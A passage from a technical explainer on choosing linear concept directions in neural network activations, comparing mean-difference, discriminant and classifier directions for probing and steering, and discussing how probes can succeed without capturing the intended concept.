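| Logistic regression | Minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))), plus a penalty on the length of w | Give the correct labels a high probability |
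| Maximum margin | Minimise ‖w‖ subject to y(w · h + b) ≥ 1 for every training input | Leave the widest possible gap between the classes |

Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1) and the two neurons vary independently within each class, with variances of 1 and 4. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry by that neuron's variance, which gives (1, 0.25). The second neuron gets less weight because its values are noisier. When neurons vary together, the discriminant direction can also use one neuron to cancel noise in another.

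The maximum-margin classifier, or support vector machine, depends only on the inputs closest to the boundary. If an input far from the boundary moves further away, w stays the same, but the mean difference changes. When no flat boundary separates the classes, researchers use a softer version that allows mistakes but adds a penalty, called the hinge loss, of max(0, 1 − y(w · h + b)) for each input.

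Some of these rules give the same direction under certain conditions. Sadeghi and Becker note that if the activation vectors in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the projection onto the discriminant direction, and logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data. When there are fewer training inputs than neurons and a flat boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression instead approaches the maximum-margin direction as its regularization penalty shrinks to zero.

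Having fewer inputs than neurons also causes a problem for the discriminant direction, because the estimated Σ then has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to each neuron's variance:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When λ is very large, the differences between the variances hardly matter and w points along the mean difference. Lowering λ gives the covariance more influence. The formula therefore describes a whole family of directions, with the mean difference at one end.

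### An example with overlapping classes

Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation vector in a layer with two neurons. An unrelated attribute adds −1, 0 or 1 times (0.6, 0.8). The attribute is equally common among examples and non-examples, so the labels contain no information about it.

| Concept | Other attribute | Activation vector | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (0.8, −0.6) |
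|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | −1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Absent | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Present | −1 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Present | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Present | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The mean difference is (1, 0), which is what the concept adds. Along this direction, a non-example at 0.6 scores above an example at 0.4, so the classes overlap and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The direction (0.8, −0.6) separates the classes perfectly because it is perpendicular to the other attribute's direction, (0.6, 0.8), so that attribute does not affect the projection. (0.8, −0.6) is also the maximum-margin direction.

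Here Σ has no inverse, because all the variation within each class lies along one line. With λ = 1/3, the regularised formula gives (0.92, −0.39), which lies between the other two directions. The non-examples then score at most 0.24 and the examples at least 0.68. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches (0.8, −0.6).

For steering, (0.8, −0.6) has a side effect. Written in terms of the concept and the other attribute,

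(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8).

Adding it raises the concept by 1.25 and lowers the other attribute by 0.75. If the concept were positive sentiment and the other attribute formality, steering with it would make the text more positive but also less formal. Adding (1, 0) instead would change only the sentiment.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Brain researchers met the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on recordings from many places in the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, point out that the right method depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue most needs to know where a cognitive function originates. A classifier's weights don't reliably show this, since a measurement may get a large weight only because it helps cancel noise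 in another.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a later brain-imaging paper, illustrates this with two measurements. The first is a behaviour score Y minus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. Their sum is exactly Y, so the best predictor weights them equally, although the second measurement is unrelated to the behaviour.

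The classifier's weight vector is often called a filter, and the vector that describes how the activations change with the concept is called a pattern. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the conversion that Haufe and colleagues derived. For a filter w, the pattern is a = Cw, where C is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the overlap example, C has the rows (0.49, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.427), so

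C(0.8, −0.6) = (0.392 − 0.192, 0.256 − 0.256) = (0.2, 0).

This points along (1, 0), so the conversion takes a direction that was good for reading the concept and recovers what the concept adds. Sadeghi and Becker show that the same conversion always turns the discriminant direction into the mean difference.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply this idea to concept activation vectors. They model each neuron's activation as a linear function of the concept label and use the slopes as the vector, instead of a classifier's weights. With yes-or-no labels, this vector is proportional to the mean difference.

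To test this, they used images in which they knew what the concept changed. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. For each image, they took the difference between the activation vectors with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the mean difference had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine did. The support vector machine separated the classes better, as expected. Because the test defines the true direction as a change in the activations, it supports the mean difference only for estimating the direction of that change.

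Rescaling a neuron shows why one direction can't always represent both what a concept adds to the activations and how to read it from them. Suppose we double the values of neuron 1 in the overlap example and halve the later weights that use it, so that the network's output stays the same. The concept now adds (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). To get the same readings as before, we have to halve the first weight of the reading direction, changing (0.8, −0.6) to (0.4, −0.6). The two vectors change in opposite ways. Pahde and colleagues scaled one coordinate by 1,000 in a similar toy example, and the logistic regression weights moved away from the concept's true direction while the mean difference still followed it.

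The choice of direction can reverse a TCAV result. Suppose the later layers compute a class score of n₁ + 2n₂ in the overlap example, where n₁ and n₂ are the values of the two neurons. The concept adds (1, 0), so it raises the class score by 1. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is also 1 for every input, so the TCAV score is 1. Along (0.8, −0.6), the sensitivity is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0 and one would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the class score. The original TCAV method can produce this error because it uses classifier weights as the direction.

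### Linearly represented and linearly accessible features

A layer usually carries many features at once, and each one can interfere with reading the others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as the same. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a weighted sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

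where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. Feature i is linearly accessible if there is also a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is approximately zᵢ.

Taking the dot product of bᵢ with the sum shows that this requires bᵢ · aᵢ to be close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ to be close to 0 for every other feature j. The representation vectors of two features don't have to be at right angles. In the overlap example, they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both features exactly. The first probe vector points in the same direction as (0.8, −0.6).

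Because bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1, the cosine similarity between a feature's two vectors is about 1 divided by the product of their lengths. In the example, it is 1/(1 × 1.25) = 0.8. Garg and colleagues prove that this similarity can be close to zero. In their construction, all the representation vectors share a large common part, all the probe vectors share a different one, and these two parts are nearly at right angles. If the common parts are three times as long as the parts specific to each feature, the cosine similarity is only about 0.1 between a feature's two vectors, but about 0.9 between the representation vectors of any two features. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, a feature's two directions must nearly coincide. The proof does not show how trained models arrange their features.

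A layer can also represent a feature linearly without making it linearly accessible. In the earlier layer where a dog adds (1, 0), a car adds (0, 1) and a bathtub adds (1, 1), no probe vector can return 1 for a dog and 0 for both a car and a bathtub, because the dot product for the bathtub is the sum of the other two.

Linear access takes more neurons than nonlinear recovery. Suppose a layer must store m features, of which at most k are active at once. If later processing can recover the features nonlinearly, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Linear access needs a number that grows nearly as fast as the square of k, but the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

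Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch (2024) tried to unify the directions for reading and changing a concept by using a causal inner product. An inner product generalises the dot product by first multiplying one of the vectors by a fixed matrix M. They choose M so that concepts that can vary independently have vectors at right angles under this inner product. In the overlap example, a matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125) does this. It turns (1, 0) into the earlier probe vector, (1, −0.75), so (1, 0) can be used both to read and to change the concept. However, researchers have to estimate M, and a bad estimate brings the interference back.

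### How much the fitted directions differ

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as a developer's system prompt that asks for structured data and a user's message that asks for plain prose. They fitted three directions for the same attribute, whose instruction the model would follow, and predicted it from the activation vector of the last token before the answer. The discriminant direction reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97 at its best layer, logistic regression 0.92 and the mean difference 0.81.

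The directions were far from parallel. The average absolute cosine similarity across layers was 0.022 between the mean difference and the discriminant direction, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic regression direction, and 0.296 between the discriminant and logistic regression directions. For comparison, the average for two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream is about 0.012.

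A flat boundary has only one normal vector, apart from its sign, so the three directions must belong to different boundaries. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them as normal vectors of the same one. The three directions also differed in accuracy. A classifier that used only which instructions were in conflict, how they were worded and who gave which one reached 0.80, so the mean difference added almost nothing. The result is better evidence that the discriminant and logistic regression directions can differ while both work well. The very low similarity between the discriminant direction and the mean difference may be partly due to the small λ of 0.000001. With so little regularisation, neurons or combinations of neurons that hardly vary can get very large weights.

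Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, found smaller differences. They reduced each activation vector to 64 numbers, then fitted directions that separate rhetorical questions on social media from questions that ask for information. Logistic regression and the hinge loss gave nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between the mean difference and these two directions was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter questions and about 0.5 on Reddit questions. Reducing the vectors may explain some of the greater agreement, because it removes many of the directions in which activations vary little.

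These differences affected which questions looked most rhetorical. On the Reddit questions, the mean difference had nearly the same AUROC as the classifiers, but only about 40% of the questions in the top fifth for one direction were also in the top fifth for the other. A researcher who reads the highest-scoring texts to find out what a direction represents could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which rule produced the direction.

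Using the same rule on different examples can also give different directions. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba, using pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They repeatedly split the topics into two halves, each with 28 or 32 pairs, fitted a mean difference to each half, and took the cosine similarity between the two directions.

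When the researchers used the last token, this agreement ranged across four language models from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Logistic regression probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. Agreement was lowest, at 0.101, for Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, where a probe classified 62.5% of test messages correctly. That accuracy is low, but it shows that some information about sentiment is available even when the fitted direction is unstable.

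Low agreement can come from having too few examples, even when a stable direction exists. By a standard formula from psychological testing, doubling the number of pairs would raise an agreement of 0.10 to about 0.18, although the formula's assumptions may not hold for activation vectors. Said and colleagues also found that the mean difference agreed better between halves than logistic regression weights did in all 23 combinations they could compare, though they used only one penalty setting.

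A direction with high agreement can also represent the wrong concept. In one model, the direction for Yoruba sentiment at an early layer had an agreement of 0.94, but its cosine similarity with a direction for sentence length was 0.997, so the researchers had reproducibly found length instead of sentiment. They therefore excluded layers where the two directions were too similar, which can remove the influence of length but not of other unintended differences.

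### Which directions steer best

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made an influential early comparison of mean differences and trained probes in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), a study of how language models represent true and false statements. According to Sadeghi and Becker, it was one of the studies that found the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. Marks and Tegmark also used a mean difference corrected for covariance as a probe. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method, uses the mean difference without this correction.

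To find where between the two directions steering works best, Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ, along with the mean difference itself, in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They fitted directions for truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and for sentiment, using Yelp reviews. They measured detection by AUROC, and steering by how much the model's preference shifted towards true answers or positive words.

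A direction could look better for steering simply because a given push along it changes the model's output more. To correct for this, the researchers used KL divergence to measure how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that caused the same average change.

The best direction for detection came from λ near τ, the average variance per coordinate within a class. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For both concepts in all three models, steering worked best at higher values of λ, from 10τ to 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference.

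The gap could have arisen because the texts used to fit the directions differed from the steering prompts. For sentiment, the directions were fitted on the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". In a control experiment, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they used the same question-and-answer format for both tasks and removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt.

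The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The researchers chose the best value of λ on one set of held-out inputs and measured its effect on another.

| Concept and model | At λ = τ, original texts | At λ = τ, matched texts | At the best λ, original texts | At the best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
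| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection in all six cases. But the results don't support the stronger claim that the mean difference itself steers best. For truthfulness in Gemma, even the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference, mainly because removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. For sentiment, most of the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared when the texts matched.

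Much of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the concept. The effect is then proportional to the strength of the push times its cosine similarity with the mean difference. At the detection end of the family, this similarity was 0.25 to 0.46. Pushes there could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the limit on side effects, which wasn't enough to compensate for the low similarity. This calculation predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, but it underestimated some effects, so other parts of the push must also matter.

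Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and the order held in 59 of 60 cases. They also tried rotating the activation vector towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it. The order held in the four cases where the rotation had a large enough side effect for a comparison.

The experiments tested only single directions from one family, in three models, and did not include trained probes. They measured side effects only on neutral text, so two directions with the same score could still disrupt the task by different amounts. The truthfulness directions came from the same collection of questions as the tests. A shift towards the true answer doesn't always change which answer the model gives.

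The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, steering towards "unknown" with the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best direction for detection raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. Most of the examples used to fit these directions were questions that the model already declined to answer, so the directions may represent a tendency to decline more than a lack of knowledge.

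Researchers also need to treat reading and steering directions differently when transferring them between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activation vectors of each pair of models. A steering direction is a change in activations, so they applied the map from the first model to the second. A reading direction is a set of weights, so they applied the transpose of the reverse map to keep its scores approximately the same. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred reading directions kept 81 to 91% of the margin by which the target model's AUROC exceeded 0.5. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than the neutral texts used to train them.

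Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that a direction with excellent accuracy could steer poorly. They tried to make Llama follow the system prompt more often in four kinds of conflict. Without steering, it did so in 13.2% of coherent answers. The discriminant direction separated the outcomes best at the layer they used, but steering along it raised the share to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. They then fitted a separate logistic regression direction for each kind of conflict and averaged the four. Steering along the average raised the share to 53.0%. At a lower steering strength, the average reached 39.5%, while each direction alone reached 11 to 26%.

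Averaging may help because it cancels the parts of each direction that concern only one kind of conflict, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't steer with the plain mean difference, so we can't tell whether it would have done better than the averaged direction. It also matters to check the text as well as the score, because one direction appeared to produce 27.6% compliance even though 98.3% of the answers were repetitive loops.

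More than one direction can steer the same behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed mean-difference directions for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model using seven types of prompt. Different prompts gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions steered about equally well overall. Success depended more on the behaviour, and steering was more reliable when the behaviour's examples and non-examples were well separated along the mean difference.

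That finding is consistent with the poor steering of the most accurate directions, because Braun compared different behaviours using the same fitting rule, whereas the other two studies compared different directions for the same concept. Good separation along the mean difference is a sign that a concept will be easy to steer, but it does not follow that one should steer along another direction because it separates the same examples better.

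## What a successful separation shows

When a direction separates examples of a concept from non-examples, it shows that the layer's activation vectors contain enough information to tell the two groups apart. Separation alone does not establish the stronger conclusion that the direction tracks the intended concept, or the strongest, that the network uses the concept to produce its output. For example, if a probe separates photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs, but every wolf in the collection stands in snow, the probe may have learned to detect snow. Even if it does detect wolves, the later layers may not use the part of the activation vector that it reads.

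### Separation in high dimensions

Perfect separation of the training data says very little, because a layer usually has more neurons than there are training inputs. A linear classifier on a layer with d neurons has d weights and an offset b, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. To fit the labels exactly, it is enough to solve

w · h + b = y

for every training input, where y is +1 for an example and −1 for a non-example. With n inputs, this gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the activation vectors are in general position, a solution exists for every possible labelling. General position here means that no vector lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others.

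With two neurons, a straight line can fit any two-way labelling of three inputs whose activations don't lie on one line. It can fail with four, such as when the activations form the corners of a square and opposite corners share a label. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a flat boundary can fit any two-way labelling of up to 4,097 texts whose activations are in general position, even if a coin toss decided each label.

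Results for real concepts fit this argument. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe for each of 148 concepts in the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without. All 148 probes classified every training photograph correctly, but their accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 81%.

The training data also don't determine a single direction, since many boundaries can separate so few points in so large a space. Without a penalty on their length, the weights of a logistic regression grow without limit, and the direction they approach depends on the training algorithm. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that Adam, a common algorithm, gives noticeably different weights from plain gradient descent, which approaches the maximum-margin direction.

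### Random labels as a control

Testing a probe on held-out data can show that it has fitted chance patterns, but not that it has memorised items that occur in both the training and held-out sets. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that predict a word's part of speech from its activation vector in ELMo, an early language model. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe could therefore do well by identifying each word and outputting its usual tag, even if the vectors contained nothing else about grammar.

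Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so that "the" might count as a plural noun in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising words from the training sentences. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

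| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at learning arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a neural network did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). These results are a reason to prefer linear probes, although even a linear probe memorised a lot.

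Two later papers criticise the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task removes the ambiguity of real language. "Run" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but it has only one random tag, so a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task as well as any probe could. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Replacing the trained language model with one that had random weights substantially lowered accuracy on the control task, so this accuracy must also depend on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activation vectors.

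Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers supports the same conclusion. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The control detects only memorised words, so a probe that relies on some other cue, such as a word's position in the sentence, can still have high selectivity. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

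### Concept vectors without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested directly how well a probe can do without learning the intended concept. For the concept "horse", their procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further photographs without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one.
3. Train a second probe that treats these 50 false positives as the examples and uses the same 50 non-examples as before.
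4. Test both probes on the same held-out photographs, half of which contain a horse.

No horse appears in the second probe's training data. Even so, probes of this kind averaged 74% accuracy over the 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, such as that between horses and pasture.

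Both probes had the same non-examples, which makes their similarity of 0.62 less striking. If three groups of images, A, B and N, have average activation vectors that differ only by chance, the mean differences A − N and B − N will have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in a high-dimensional space, because they share the chance deviations of N. Logistic regression directions may overlap for the same reason. The procedure also picks images that score highly along the ordinary probe's direction, which pulls the new direction towards the ordinary one.

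The accuracy of 74% is better evidence, since chance deviations wouldn't help on held-out photographs. But the ordinary probe, which was trained on horses, selected the false positives. If it had learned the shape of a four-legged animal, it would also pick out cows, and a probe trained on cows would recognise many horses by their legs. The result shows that a probe can reach high accuracy without the concept, but not how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the background.

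Images generated to have a high projection onto the "car" direction contained roads and vegetation. The roads and vegetation became much less prominent when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the direction's component along the false-positive direction. At the average similarity of 0.62, that component accounts for 0.62² ≈ 38% of a direction's squared length. For "building", the probe often gave weight to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

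### Measures of alignment

Since accuracy can't reveal this problem, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose other ways to measure how well a direction matches its concept. All the photographs come with outlines of the objects in them, and the measures use these outlines:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test photograph with a random image that doesn't contain the concept.
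- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that come from inside the object's outline.
- Robustness measures how little an irrelevant change to the picture, such as a new background, moves the activation vector along the direction. If the change shifts the activation vector by Δ, robustness is 1 minus the average of |u · Δ| / ‖Δ‖.

They compared several rules for fitting a direction, including one that trains the contributions at each position to match the object's outline.

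| Fitting rule | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Average of logistic regression and outline directions | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |

With new backgrounds, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 83% to 55%, which is close to guessing. Directions trained on outlines did best on the alignment measures but worst on ordinary photographs. Giving each channel the same weight at every position in the image improved hard accuracy for all four rules, raising it to 0.607 for the outline directions, but no rule came close to full alignment.

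Each measure has a weakness. An object pasted onto a random background looks unlike anything in the network's training data, so some of the fall in accuracy may occur because the network fails to recognise the object. A probe can also lose accuracy if the new backgrounds shift all its scores past the threshold without changing their order. The segmentation score is hard to judge without knowing how large the objects are, because contributions spread evenly over the image would give a score equal to the share of the image that the object covers. Robustness is high for nearly any direction in a large layer. A random direction would average about 0.99 with 4,096 neurons, so the 0.938 for logistic regression means that a new background moves activations more along the probe's direction than along a random one.

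The mean difference was fairly accurate with few photographs but didn't improve with more. If 99 of 100 examples show a horse in a pasture, the single horse on a beach hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to get that photograph right. Despite these problems, the directions were not arbitrary. With every fitting rule, the TCAV scores for the concept "dog" averaged about 0.7 across dog breeds and stayed close to 0.5 for most other classes.

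### Tests on shifted data

With text, a test similar to cutting out the background is to change something that should make no difference to the concept. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto did this in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) for probes that detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on American medical licensing exams, with a right answer and a wrong one. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's shorthand notes and casual internet writing.

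Logistic regression probes trained on the textbook versions averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on held-out textbook questions. The probes used the last token of the question in four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much the AUROC fell when one thing changed.

| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.03 |
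| Another writing style | 0.10 |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA the probe was of little use, with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60, although the task was still to tell right medical answers from wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues suspected the question format and rewrote 100 MedMCQA items in the style of MedQA, but the AUROC hardly changed (0.559 compared with 0.561). They also argue that style and specialty together can't account for the drop. By elimination, they suggest that the cause is how the exam writers construct the items, most likely the wrong answers, but they didn't test this.

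In that case, a direction for "correct" would partly be a direction for "reads like a right answer in MedQA". Difficulty may matter too. If a model hasn't learned the answer to a question, no probe of its activations can show whether a given answer is correct.

The comparison slightly favours robustness to style, because Mishra and colleagues reported the layer that did best on each style's test questions but kept the layer fixed for the other collections. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the fall for style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, which is smaller than the fall for MedMCQA but possibly larger than the fall for MMLU-medical.

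Some of the loss came from narrow training data, because a probe trained on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.06 on the three non-textbook styles. The probes also tended to classify correct sentences with an explicit negation as incorrect. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the textbook probe reached an AUROC of 0.695 and 0.680 in the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 in the smaller ones.

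Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe on shuffled labels, and its AUROC was 0.488. They take this to confirm that the real probe detects correctness. Shuffling rules out some flaws in the experiment, such as test answers leaking into the training data. But it breaks the link between the labels and every cue, so it can't distinguish a probe that detects correctness from one that detects the typical wording of the exam's wrong answers.

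A shift can also break the way a probe combines tokens without affecting the direction itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. For the long test prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. Harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

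| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

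The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because a 100-token request makes up only 1/9,000 of an average over 900,000 tokens. The probe in the second row uses a linear direction trained in the same way, but takes the highest value of a moving average in which the current token counts for half, the previous one for a quarter, and so on. It catches nearly all the attacks, so the direction must still respond to them in long prompts.

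A probe that scores a prompt by its highest token value also flags harmless text. Long prompts have so many tokens that one is more likely to pass the threshold by accident, and the probe flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. It also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8.2% when the token values were simply averaged. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, flagged no harmless long prompts but missed most long attacks. Using its highest average over ten tokens reduced the missed attacks to 3.0%, while 1.2% of harmless long prompts were flagged. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

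### Attributes that a layer carries without using

A direction may track its concept under every shift and still have no role in the network's output. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts, from one layer, whether a language model will refuse a request. The probe's success shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers may encode something else, such as an alarming word, that affects both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations and counting refusals gives evidence of how that change affects refusal on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

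A layer can carry an attribute as a by-product of computing something else. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of a number x. One neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. The input 3 gives the activation vector (3, 0), and −3 gives (0, 3). Their projections onto (0.71, −0.71) are 2.12 and −2.12, so a probe can tell positive from negative inputs perfectly. But the next layer uses only the sum, which is 3 in both cases, so nothing later in the network depends on the sign.

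Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the network never uses. Suppose a network takes in two numbers, and in every available input the second is a complicated function of the first. Even if the network treats the numbers as unrelated, its activation vectors will still reflect this relationship. Some interpretability researchers therefore argue that studying one layer's activations by themselves tends to reveal features of the activations, which need not be features of the model. In their view, a method for choosing directions has to take into account what the network does with the activations.

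Others reply that these examples show only that the approach can fail. They consider a layer's activation vector a reasonable place to start because it contains everything the later layers receive. A researcher can then change the activation along a direction and see whether the output responds. Knowing that a network represents "red" and "square" may also be useful, even if the network combines them differently from the researcher's description. The critics answer that relying on this test concedes their point, since the evidence about the model then comes from its later computation. They add that an effect on the output is weak confirmation, because changing the activation along a direction that merely resembles one the network uses will also have an effect.

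The objection applies when someone uses a direction to help explain the network's behaviour. It doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to measure an attribute, such as how much of a company report concerns the environment.

### Removal tests

One way to check whether a network uses an attribute is to remove it from the activations and see what changes. For a single direction u, this means replacing the activation vector a with

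a − (a · u)u,

which has a projection of zero onto u. In the absolute-value example, removing (0.71, −0.71) turns both (3, 0) and (0, 3) into (1.5, 1.5). The sign is gone, but the next layer still returns 3, so the test correctly shows that it made no use of the sign.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as a word's part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its ability to predict words. Probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected word prediction. Researchers therefore can't use probe accuracy to rank properties by their importance to the network.

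If removing an attribute's direction doesn't change the model's output, a second copy of the attribute along another direction may have compensated, as the vowel neurons in Llama 3.1 8B did for one another. A researcher can remove such copies by fitting a new probe after each removal and removing its direction too, until no linear probe predicts the attribute better than guessing, but a nonlinear copy could remain.

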